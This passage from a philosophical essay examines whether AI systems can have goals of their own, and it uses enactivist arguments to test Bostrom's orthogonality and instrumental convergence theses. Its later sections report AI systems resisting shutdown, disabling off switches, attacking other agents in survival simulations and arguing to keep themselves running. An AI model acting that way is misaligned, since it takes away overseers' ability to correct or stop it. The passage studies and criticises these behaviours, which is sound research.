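A programmer can also easily satisfy the three equations by defining three functions that ignore their inputs, so that f always returns b, b always returns Φ, and Φ always returns f. Then f(a) = b, Φ(b) = f and b(f) = Φ. This shows that a computer program can contain a circle of this kind. It does not refute Rosen, whose full model puts further conditions on the functions. The program also doesn't make anything, since the programmer wrote all three functions before it ran.

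Jaeger concedes that a program could emulate autopoietic processes at some level, citing work on the λ-calculus, a formal language in which functions can operate on other functions. But he points out that no current AI method is built on those principles, and he relies on arguments from Rosen and others that any such simulation must leave something out.

Bishop and Nasuto's use of Rosen's result faces a further difficulty, because they warn throughout against confusing a map with its territory, and Rosen's equations are a map of a cell. A theorem about the equations applies to real cells only if cells have the structure that the equations give them, which is a question for biologists. If cells do have that structure, we return to the dispute about simulation, and must ask whether a computer that reproduces the structure also has the norm.

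### Problems that nobody has defined

Jaeger takes the contrast between large and small worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a starting state, a goal state and a finite set of steps that might lead from one to the other, as in chess. In a large world, an organism first has to work out what its problem is. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general. A program must decide what is relevant before it can list the options worth considering, but deciding that is another problem with its own list of options, and so on.

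He thinks that even a bacterium copes with this regress, because it has evolved mechanisms for telling food from poison. It does so without reasoning, because natural selection left it with receptors that respond to some chemicals but not to others. Training similarly makes a neural network more sensitive to some features of its input than to others. If inherited receptors solve the problem of relevance for a bacterium, it is hard to see why trained parameters could not solve it for a program.

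Jaeger answers that nothing is relevant to the program itself, because it is not trying to stay alive. He may be right, but this repeats the argument from self-production, so the existence of ill-defined problems gives no independent support to the in-principle claim.

Jaeger also says that nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from it. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that an AI agent looking for the cause of a slow program may spend an hour in the wrong files. He could reply that everything the agent finds still arrives in a format that people designed, but a bacterium also detects only what its receptors allow.

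In 2026 the evidence on how well AI systems handle such problems was mixed. Agents could work for hours on a vague request, but the OpenLife agents, which had no assigned task, never found a way to pay their own running costs. Bishop and Nasuto also cite Griffiths and colleagues (2026), who are sympathetic to computational accounts of the mind but concede that current language models lack goal management and do not revise their own models of the world.

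Jaeger predicted that algorithms could not compete with people at handling ill-defined problems or choosing goals. The long runs count against his prediction about ill-defined problems, and the OpenLife agents' failure fits his prediction about goals. Neither result shows whether a system is an agent in the enactive sense, because both concern how well a system meets a standard, and agency depends partly on where the standard comes from. Even if the OpenLife agents had made a lot of money, the researchers would still have set their standard of success. Nor does their failure show that they had no norms, since animals have norms and also fail to find food.

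Further successes by computer programs would still cause trouble for Jaeger, because he ties intelligence to agency. He includes setting one's own goals in his definition of general intelligence, so a program without goals of its own could match people at everything else and still not count as generally intelligent. If such a program appeared, he could go on denying that it was an agent, but he would have to explain what it lacked the intelligence to do. It might be simpler to admit that intelligence, meaning skill at solving problems, does not require agency.

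## Whether a genuine agent could have goals fixed from outside

If intelligence does not require agency, engineers could build a very capable program and give it almost any target they liked. According to the strong claim, they would lose this freedom if the program became a genuine agent, because no genuine agent could have its final goals fixed from outside.

In the 2021 paper that discusses biobots, Bruiger argues for something like this from three premises:

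1. To be fully autonomous, and so to be an agent, a system must be autopoietic.
2. An autopoietic system can have only one final goal, its own existence.
3. A system that is not autopoietic has no goals of its own, only those of its programmers.

Bruiger concludes that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is "simply untrue" of agents, because they may differ in intelligence but all have the same final goal. The thesis doesn't apply to tools either, because they have no goals of their own to combine with their intelligence. A person can still tell an agent to fetch coffee, but he thinks the agent would treat the order as a request and weigh it against its own priorities.

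The strong claim alone does not contradict Bostrom, but Bruiger's second premise does, because Bostrom explicitly allows for agents that place no final value on their own survival.

### Where a goal came from, what it is and whether it can change

"Fixed from outside" can mean that somebody else caused the agent to have the goal, that somebody else decided what the goal is, whether or not it benefits the agent, or that the agent cannot change the goal.

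Where a goal comes from, whether the agent can change it, and whether it benefits the agent are separate questions. A girl may get her love of music from her parents and lose interest at fifteen. A man may decide on his own to count the sand grains on a beach, which does him no more good than a goal a designer might have picked. A bacterium cannot replace the norm of staying viable, although nobody gave it that norm. Besides criticizing imposed criteria, Rafiee and Sutton object that designers specify an AI system's goals in advance as fixed conditions. A designer could meet this objection by letting a program revise its goals, though its first goals would still come from the designer.

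Enactivists judge a system by its present organisation, whether it arose by chance or was made by a chemist, so they have little reason to care where its goals came from. Natural selection is also an outside influence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) derives values from autopoiesis, as enactivists do, and describes an organism's instinctive values as its internal version of "the fitness demands imposed by natural selection". If those demands can become an animal's own values, it is hard to see why an engineer's demands never could. An engineer has intentions, unlike natural selection, but the definition of an intrinsic norm does not mention intentions.

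On the enactivist account, an intrinsic norm needs some activity that sustains itself and could fail to do so. A designer therefore cannot give an agent the goal of making paper clips just by writing down a number for it to maximise. Making paper clips would have to contribute to something the agent keeps going, such as its metabolism or a habit. This requirement restricts how a goal can be connected to the agent, but it may not rule out many goals.

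Whether an agent can change its goals depends on which norm we consider. A habit dies out if the agent stops repeating it, so a trainer cannot guarantee it will last. But a cell will always need to stay viable for as long as it is a cell.

### Whether survival is the only final goal

Bruiger's second premise conflicts with Di Paolo's proposal that any self-sustaining, precarious pattern of activity can create its own norm. If Di Paolo is right, the smoker's habit and the octopus's care for her eggs have standards that do not come from survival. Bruiger acknowledges that people pursue goals that seem independent of their existence as organisms, and sometimes contrary to it. He replies that people can adopt any goal only as an ideal, and that in fact their embodied existence still motivates them "very much". But his premise requires the much stronger claim that nothing else motivates them as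 a final goal.

Bruiger also considers the suggestion that organisms preserve themselves in order to reproduce. He sees no need to count reproduction as a goal, because it is simply a condition for metabolism to continue. But in the octopus's case, only her offspring's metabolism continues, and a line of descent is not an autopoietic system.

Single cells are also a problem for Bruiger's premise. Damaged cells in an animal's body often use energy to take themselves apart in an orderly way. The cell is the standard example of an autopoietic system, yet here its own machinery destroys it. Bruiger could say that such a cell serves the body, which is the real agent, but this would not help his premise if Weber and Varela are right that a multicellular animal is not itself autopoietic.

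He also seems to treat a condition for pursuing goals as the aim of pursuing them. A cellist has to breathe to play, but breathing is not why she plays. The argument from self-production shows at most that an organism has to meet a certain standard to go on existing, not that everything else it does is a means to meeting that standard. On Heylighen's account, the mechanisms by which an organism tells good from bad are partly independent and never combine into a single measure of value. Taste makes an animal spit out a bitter berry, and pain makes it pull back from a thorn, but neither response relies on an overall goal of existing.

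Bruiger suggests that people might educate an artificial agent as they do a child, but he warns that it "likely would form its own values and goals", which its educators could not predict. But if existence were its only possible final goal, they could predict the most important fact about its values in advance.

Even if the premise were true, it would not support the strong claim much. Every agent would have the same final goal and would be unable to change it, and Bruiger says the idea of an alterable final goal "seems nonsensical". An engineer would therefore give an agent its final goal simply by building it, though neither she nor the agent could choose what that goal was.

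### Goals, targets and possible agents

Bruiger denies in the third premise that a chess program wants to win. The program may not want to, but it still picks moves that tend to lead to winning. *The Superintelligent Will* already allows for highly capable systems without anything like human beliefs and desires, so a defender of orthogonality can call what such a system pursues a "target" and restate the thesis as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any target. The third premise gives no reason to doubt this version of the thesis.

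*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI, distinguishes philosophical autonomy, which involves an inner sense of agency, from operational autonomy, which does not. It argues that independent goal-setting, strategic deception and self-preservation look exactly the same either way, so the difference doesn't matter to anyone who has to manage the behaviour. "Exactly the same" is too strong without evidence, since a system with needs of its own might act differently in a situation that nobody trained it for. That would be a reason to test how the two kinds of system behave, but not to assume that a system without needs can't pursue a target.

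Facts about organisms do not settle the question either. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. All the agents we know of descend from creatures that survived long enough to reproduce, so we would expect them to care about survival even if other kinds of agent were possible. Bruiger might answer that his second premise is about what it means to be an agent and does not generalise from organisms. In that case, a highly intelligent system devoted to making paper clips could still exist, and he would only have shown that we should not call it an agent.

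### Heylighen's argument from relevance

Heylighen makes a different objection to orthogonality, meant to cover tools as well. Like Jaeger, he thinks intelligence depends on telling what is relevant, and he argues that this requires values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. Nobody could search them all, and the real world has no limit on what might happen next. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem.

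Heylighen thinks language models avoid this problem by predicting plausible continuations of text that people wrote. People's values influenced what they wrote, so a model learns those values along with the facts. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with a condemnation. He infers that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

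We can't infer which final goals are possible from an agent's need to ignore most options. Chess programs choose good moves without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. In losing chess, where a player wins by getting rid of all her pieces, a program needs a different way of choosing which moves to consider, but it can play just as well. Each goal may need its own filter for relevance, and we would need a further argument to show that some goals could never have one.

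Heylighen's discussion of safety also weakens his inference. He says developers have to train language models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or blackmail notes. That would be unnecessary if the models' knowledge were inseparable from good values. He may still be right that models trained on human writing tend to favour ordinary human values, but that tendency would come from how people happen to make the models, and Bostrom's thesis allows for it.

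### A cell that has to work for its food

The following example, which is not from the literature, shows how far someone could influence an agent's goals by controlling what it needs. Suppose a real cell has the chemistry of Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell and dies if food stays below about 1.095. An engineer wants it to turn a tiny wheel. She keeps food at 1.4 while the wheel turns and lets it fall to 1 when the wheel stops. When the cell detects that its metabolite, A, is running down, it pushes the wheel.

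While the cell turns the wheel, it settles at A ≈ 7.57. If it stops, it must start again within about 5.3 time units to survive. During that time its norm requires more food, which turning the wheel provides, so the task is good for the cell by its own norm. The engineer chose the wheel and the feeding schedule, but the cell falls apart without food regardless of what she wants.

The cell's norm does not require it to work all the time, though. If it works in bursts that are too short for A to change much in between, only the average food level matters:

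average food = 1.4p + f(1 − p)

Here p is the share of time the cell spends working, and f is the food level when it rests. With f at 1, the average stays above 1.095 if the cell works a little more than 24% of the time. At 25%, the cell settles at A ≈ 4, which is close to the tipping point of about 3.3 but enough to live on. If the engineer cut off all food during rests, the cell would have to work about 78% of the time. She wants the wheel to turn constantly, but no level of f makes the cell's norm require that.

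Now suppose the cell finds a patch of food at 1.2 that the engineer does not control. This food is poorer than hers, so the cell would settle at about 5.63 instead of 7.57. But the cell is viable there, so its norm no longer requires it to turn the wheel. The task was good for the cell only as a means to food. Like the only employer in town, the engineer controlled what the cell had to do to survive, but she did not give it a new final goal.

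A trainer might have more success fixing an agent's goals by instilling habits. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot kept up a version of the wiggle they had taught it, which was never a means to food. If self-sustaining habits have norms, the trainers chose one of the robot's norms, and the strong claim is false about both the origin and the content of a goal. The robot is a doubtful case, since its habits may not be adaptive. Still, tobacco companies instil smoking habits in people, which an enactivist would have to explain if they say that no trainer could ever instil a habit with its own norm.

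Animal trainers use both methods, rewarding a dog with food until the behaviour becomes a habit. Such training can fail, as the cell that finds other food illustrates. *Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from artificial general intelligence, says we should expect no more of such agents than of trained animals and well-behaved people. It argues that complete alignment is incompatible with building them, even in principle, and that the best anyone can achieve is "bounded alignment", in which nearly everyone affected finds the agent's behaviour acceptable nearly all the time. But the paper treats the intelligence of living agents as the model for all general intelligence, so its conclusion about what is possible "in principle" again depends on generalising from organisms.

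### Totschnig on agents that rethink their goals

An agent might also abandon a goal because it comes to understand that goal better. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) defends this idea without appealing to self-maintenance. He calls an agent fully autonomous if it chooses its own goal or principle of action, which is what Kant meant by giving oneself the law. By this definition, a system that cannot change its predetermined goal is not fully autonomous, however cleverly it pursues the goal.

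Totschnig argues against what he calls the finality argument. According to this argument, a rational agent will never change its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal, and changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it. Totschnig replies that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world.

Totschnig borrows an example from Steve Petersen. An AI that maximises paper clips may use up all the paper and all the people who could have used the clips. It then has to decide whether a bent piece of wire that nobody can ever use is still a paper clip. Petersen suggested that a purely technical description of the object might avoid the question, but Totschnig thinks that technical terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. The metre, for instance, is defined by how far light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Chemists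 once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and a modern chemist ordered to collect it would have to guess what the people who gave the order would want now.

This shows that no designer can settle every future question about what a goal means, but not that the meaning will change much. When scientists adopted the present definition of the metre in 1983, carpenters did not have to change how they made tables. Totschnig grants that he is speculating about how far an AI's understanding of its goal would shift.

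He puts more weight on a second argument, which he calls "incontrovertible". An AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would not pursue "just any goal" that people gave it. But an agent might conclude that nothing justifies its goal and still pursue it. Someone who learns that evolution gave her a taste for sugar because her ancestors were often short of food does not lose the taste as a result. Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but Bostrom points out that orthogonality does not depend on Hume being right. It would hold as long as an agent could have desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced.

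Totschnig could answer that such an agent is irrational. Bostrom can reply with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future suffering except what will happen on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

Totschnig thinks a general AI would probably change its goal, whether values come from the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution or its own will. The claim seems weakest in the last case, because an agent whose values come from its own will could keep willing what its designers wanted.

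Bostrom warns against imagining machines in our own image, while Totschnig says his opponents imagine a general intelligence as a larger version of today's programs. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's article, wonders whether it is meaningful to look for the right human self-image to project onto future AI. Enactivists would not start from human reflection, since they attribute norms even to bacteria. They would also deny that reflection is enough for agency, because a program that reasoned its way to a new goal might still have nothing to maintain. Some theorists who start from sense-making, such as Weinbaum and Veitas in their work on open-ended intelligence, expect an agent's goals to form along with the agent.

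### Whether an agent can be autonomous with a fixed goal

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist, replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She doubts that an agent needs to be able to change its final goal to be autonomous. Suppose an AI's highest goal is to serve humanity, and it makes paper clips until it judges there are enough, then turns to something else people need. Its highest goal never changes, but many people would call it fully autonomous. She adds that Totschnig accepts that a fully autonomous AI could discover values it cannot then alter, for example because they are objective facts. If values like that are compatible with autonomy, it isn't obvious why values people gave the AI would not be.

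Dennis also doubts that anyone could guarantee a fixed goal. The finality argument assumes that the agent can tell which of its actions would change its goal. But a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world, so a real agent's model would be imperfect, and the agent could change its goal by mistake. It might also change its goal on purpose if it didn't always choose the action with the highest expected score.

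Even Bostrom thinks that an agent might sometimes have reason to change its final goals. For example, other agents may refuse to make deals with it because they don't trust it to keep its word. It could then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify that it had. *Against Coercion* (2026) discusses whether a digital agent could similarly accept human values as part of a formal contract. It describes such an agent by its abilities, such as protecting its own continuity, starting activities by itself and responding to reasons. A value accepted this way would come from outside, but the agent would have made it its own. An enactivist would add that the agent must have something to maintain that breaking the contract could harm.

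### Kiefer on caring and being alive

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that only living systems can care about anything, and that people can instil values only in systems that are able to value. Deep alignment would mean sharing values with such a system, whereas a chatbot might only behave as though it shared our values.

His explanation relies on entropy, which measures how widely something is spread over its possible states. He thinks living things tend to increase entropy within the limits that their bodies and knowledge set. One example is a measure called empowerment, which is high when an agent's actions give it control over many different outcomes:

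I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about which state will follow when we do not know the agent's action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains when we do. If four equally likely actions reliably lead to four different states, empowerment for that choice is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same state, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If the four states are equally likely whatever the agent does, it is 2 − 2 = 0. An agent that maximises this quantity keeps its options open without aiming at any one outcome.

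A programmer can write the same formula into a simulation, so the formula cannot be what makes something alive. Kiefer says the difference is physical. Engineers suppress random fluctuations in a digital circuit so that they don't flip its 0s and 1s. In a living thing, he argues, fluctuations help produce what it does, and its thinking cannot be separated from its physical processes. He compares the electricity in a computer to the fire in a sign made of burning letters, since anything else that glowed would carry the message equally well.

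This leads Kiefer to his version of the strong claim, that goals can be permanently fixed only in systems that are not really agents. A simulated agent might learn to rewrite its own reward function, but its present reward function would determine whether it did so. Its program works as "a transcendent law of its universe". In a living thing, by contrast, every level of control can in principle change. People change their habits, for example, and he cites evidence of lasting changes even in innate fear responses.

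However, a goal that could change may still last a lifetime, as many parents' concern for their children does. The contrast with computers is also less sharp than Kiefer suggests, since an agent running on a computer could rewrite its reward function by mistake, for the reason Dennis gives.

Kiefer does not support Bruiger's second premise, and he rejects the strong claim about where goals come from and what they are. He denies that a drive for self-preservation at any cost is the essence of agency, at least if "self" means one particular body. He also accepts that people might give an artificial agent values through design, culture or education, provided it was capable of valuing.

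His standard for being alive is also much looser than the enactivists'. He treats a fire as a simple form of life, whereas they need to explain why a candle flame has no norms. He accepts that plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings on his account, but says that agreement on particular goals requires more, such as a shared culture. So even if an agent may have to be alive to care about anything, that does little to determine what it cares about.

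### The form of the strong claim that survives

An agent could owe its final goals to somebody else, because an outsider can help to bring about the organisation that gives the agent its norms. The strong claim is false if it denies this. An outsider could probably sometimes choose what those goals were, too, at least for enactivists who accept that habits can have norms of their own. An agent also need not be able to change every final goal. If one self-maintaining activity held an agent together, and that activity included a task, the agent could not give up the task without falling apart.

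A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that nobody can give an agent a final goal merely by specifying it. A designer has to build or train the agent so that pursuing the goal is part of an activity the agent itself sustains, and the goal lasts only as long as that activity does. Neither writing a reward function nor controlling the agent's food supply is enough by itself.

This version is compatible with nearly everything Bostrom says about orthogonality. It might exclude a few goals that are hard to connect with any self-sustaining activity, and the clearest candidate is a final goal of ceasing to exist. Bruiger suspects that Bostrom wrote "more or less any final goal" to allow for that case.

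## What the account implies about danger from AI

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis worries people because it suggests that a capable system with almost any final goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Jaeger, Bruiger and Ali Hossaini of King's College London start from a different idea of self-preservation, holding that only a system that maintains itself, as an organism does, has goals of its own. But they disagree about what people should fear.

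### The same premise and different warnings

Jaeger thinks a true artificial agent is extremely unlikely, so he sees the danger in the software people already use. He worries about deceptive applications and about how programs change human behaviour. In his view, alignment means adjusting powerful tools to human needs, largely through politics. He also wants designers to make programs easy to tell apart from real agents, and quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of "counterfeit people" with counterfeit money.

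This advice suits a chatbot that someone mistakes for a friend. It is less helpful for AI agents that run commands on other people's computers, because Jaeger expected algorithms to rely on human beings "to mediate their effect on the world". He could reply that such an agent is just another dangerous tool, but that would mean present-day tools can do some of the things he told people not to worry about.

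Bruiger takes the prospect of artificial agents more seriously and advises against building any. An agent would act on its own behalf by default, and he sees little advantage in that for its makers. He prefers "oracles", which answer questions, and tools for specific tasks. He draws on a 2019 proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler for a collection of AI services that would suggest options for people to choose from.

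Bruiger admits that it is hard to say when makers should stop adding abilities to a tool. A voice-activated coffee maker seems harmless. Its makers could let it order its own beans, then manage its own water and electricity, then control a robot body that brings coffee to bed. By his definition, even the last version would still be a tool, since none of these additions makes it produce itself. If the last version is more worrying than the first, the reason must be something other than autopoiesis, such as how much the machine can do without human approval.

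In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) argues that the nearer threat is organism-like agency in digital systems, which would not need much intelligence. He defines an agent as a system that captures energy, uses it to maintain itself and can reproduce. Bacteria did all this long before anything had a brain, and he says they kill more people than smart bombs do. A simple robot that could make its own replacements might spread the way zebra mussels do when they reach a new lake.

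He recommends engineering standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings. He also proposes a search for agency that nobody designed, modelled on the search for radio signals from aliens. Investigators would check digital systems for unusual energy use, and if they found an agent, they could contain it with methods from epidemiology.

These measures would not identify agents very well. A solar-powered parking meter takes energy directly from its surroundings, while the OpenLife agents ran on electricity that people paid for. An audit might find a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but the program would be doing this for its author.

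One of Hossaini's examples also weakens the link between agency and danger. He holds that viruses, unlike bacteria, are not alive, because they cannot process energy. But his list of invaders that do widespread harm without intelligence includes smallpox, a virus. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without being an agent by his definition.

### Fetching the coffee

Bruiger also makes a claim that experiments could test. He says AI systems that are not autopoietic have no concept of their own existence, so they will not act to preserve it "unless told to".

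He is answering the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued in a 2019 book that a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee once switched off. Russell repeated the argument in an online exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. There he described a small decision problem in which the machine has "no built-in survival instinct" and its only reward comes from fetching the coffee.

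Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it first disables the switch, with a 2% chance of spilling the coffee, its expected reward is 0.98. A program that always picks the option with the higher expected reward will disable the switch. Survival has no value of its own in either calculation, and the program does not need a concept of its own existence. It only needs to predict that no coffee will arrive if someone presses the switch.

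Bruiger thinks Russell has missed a step. Besides the goal of fetching coffee, someone must have given the machine a "meta-goal" of optimising, which means not letting anything obstruct the task. Bruiger is right that an ordinary coffee maker does not compare ways of making sure the coffee arrives. But this makes "unless told to" ambiguous. If it means that someone must tell the machine to preserve itself, Russell's example refutes the claim. If it only means that someone must tell the machine to do its task as well as possible, the claim holds but is not very reassuring, since people often want their machines to do exactly that. Bruiger leaves open whether a program that improves itself would inevitably come to optimise.

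LeCun replied to Russell that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and then anyone can turn it off. In the example above, staying on and being off would both be worth 0 after the delivery. A bacterium has no such task to finish, and on the enactive account it would still have to keep itself going after any particular meal. Self-preservation is therefore an end for the bacterium but only a means for the robot. LeCun's reply is less reassuring if the robot's task is to keep an office supplied with coffee, because then staying on will always be useful.

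Russell and his colleagues propose a remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which studies a robot that can disable its off switch and a person who can press it. Suppose the robot has a plan that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner, and that she will stop it only if the plan is bad. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 5, because she will prevent the loss. But a robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 has nothing to learn from her. If she stops good plans by mistake one time in five, leaving the switch alone lowers the expected value from 10 to 8.

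This remedy works because the robot's only aim is to benefit its owner. A system that preserved itself for its own sake could be just as unsure of what its owner wanted and still have something to lose if she switched it off.

An AI system might not resist shutdown even when staying on would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the others. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A system could prefer to keep running and still stop on request. The dog is also an agent in the enactive sense, so an agent can have its own norms and still obey.

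### Agents that run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested whether agents would try to preserve themselves without being told to. They put agents run by eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulated 30-by-30 grid with food on some squares. Staying still for a step used 1 unit of energy and moving used 2, while a square with food supplied 50. An agent could use 150 units to produce another agent, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that they would die without energy, but did not tell them to try to stay alive.

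When food was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test with one sentence added to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

In another experiment, agents were told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poisoned area that, according to the instructions, would soon kill any agent that entered. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked their neighbour and the share in which they complied with the treasure task.

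| Model | Attacks | Attacks when called a game | Compliance, safe route | Compliance, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
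| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models picked up survival-oriented behavior from human writing, which is full of it. They leave open whether this is real goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching.

The results vary too much between models to suggest a general instinct. Five of the eight never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of the standard trials, even though it was starving too. There also seem to have been few trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the spread of the results fits six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard wording and in one of six with the extra sentence. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

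The treasure experiment does not distinguish an agent that values survival for its own sake from one that values it only as a means to the treasure. The three models that always complied on the poisoned route got about 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If it did, even an agent that cared only about treasure would have had no reason to step into the poison.

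The instructions described a world in which agents die, kill and have descendants, and they asked each agent for its "thoughts and feelings". Although they did not mention a wish to live, a plausible continuation of that text might well describe a struggle to survive.

### Shutdown tests and a real attack

Other evidence comes from systems that had been given tasks. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and that this depended partly on how clearly the instructions told them to allow shutdown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an evaluation would score them.

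In both cases, the task explains much of the behavior without assuming that the systems value their own existence. That counts against Bruiger's claim if "told to" means that someone must tell the system to preserve itself. The models that resisted shutdown had a task to finish, and some resisted even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with the shutdown mechanism.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak evidence for it in both. Both studies relied on artificial crises and gave the models explicit goals, so the models may have been playing a role or following instructions. Neither study looked for subtler behaviour that might be expected of a system with a real stake in its own future, such as concealing abilities or gathering resources long before any threat of shutdown.

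### A copied habit, a useful step or a norm of its own

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes self-preserving behaviour to goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to survival instincts. Masumori and Ikegami attribute it to text written by humans. Each explanation may be true of different cases, and neither requires the system to have a norm of its own.

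Training text can be enough to produce behavior that looks like self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. Researchers later tested it as a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model recommended keeping itself available and cited the experience it had built up with the problem. This result does not show that training text causes such behavior in other models.

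LeCun's remark about the coffee suggests one way to tell these explanations apart: letting the system finish its task and then trying to switch it off. If it resists when it has nothing left to do, it is not resisting just to finish the task. It could still have copied the behaviour from stories in which robots plead for their lives, whether or not they have a task to finish.

Researchers can also change the description of a situation without changing its consequences. The sentence about a game did not alter the energy rules or what happened to an agent that starved, but GPT-4o attacked much less often. Masumori and Ikegami think the drop suggests that its earlier attacks may have reflected genuine survival instincts. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4o was continuing a survival story in one case and a game in the other. A person might also relax on hearing that a deadly contest was only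 a game, but she would have learned that her life was not at stake, whereas the model had no life at stake under either description.

Thorstad reports a similar result from researchers at Google DeepMind. In their tests, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained that they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been protecting themselves for their own sake, this news should have given them more reason to resist.

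*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, giving a model the same replacement decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible successor. If the model recommends keeping the old system only when it is assigned that role, the performance figures cannot explain its advice. But because the researchers assign the roles, the model may only be arguing the case its role suggests. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly cautions that a preference for staying on in its own test does not show that a model has a motive to preserve itself. It also cites work by Potter and colleagues (2026) on cases in which models act to preserve another model. A drive to preserve only oneself would not explain those cases, though living things also protect more than themselves, as when an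 octopus starves while guarding her eggs.

An enactivist would not be satisfied with any of these tests, because the origin of a behaviour does not determine whose norm it serves. Most smokers copied the habit from other people, but the habit may now have a norm of its own. A copied survival routine could likewise become the system's own if it started to sustain the organisation that produced it. Researchers would have to find out what the system loses when it stops protecting itself, and whether it would lose this without a rule someone had written to impose the loss. They would also need to see it respond more strongly as the danger grew, including when it had no task and nothing in its instructions suggested a struggle for survival.

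Masumori and Ikegami's agents fall far short of this. When one died, the program removed it from the grid, and the language model that had chosen its actions was unaffected. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore fits copying and task-following better than the start of a norm. However, it comes from few studies, and most of them tested only what models do in an emergency.

### Harm without a norm

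Hugging Face had to deal with the same attack whether the agents that carried it out had norms of their own or were only pursuing a score. Bruiger imagines a larger case, in which someone orders Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to improve its chess by taking over the internet. He accepts that this could be catastrophic, and says that it would be "an insane human decision, not Deep Blue's". That may settle who is to blame, but it would not reduce the harm.

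The weak claim, that current AI systems are not agents in the enactive sense, does not imply that those systems are safe. That conclusion would also require that only a system with something at stake can do serious damage, which is false. The smallpox virus has nothing at stake in the enactive sense, yet it has killed millions of people.

Which precautions would work depends on why a system resists shutdown. If it resists in order to finish a task, its developers can make clear that stopping takes priority, or give it tasks that end soon. If it has copied the behaviour from stories, they can change its training data. Neither measure would be reliable against a system that maintained itself for its own sake. People might then have to control what it needs to keep running, and Hossaini proposes roughly this for energy. Bruiger's advice to build tools for specific tasks is sensible even if he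 is wrong about self-preservation, because a machine with a short task soon has no reason to stay on.
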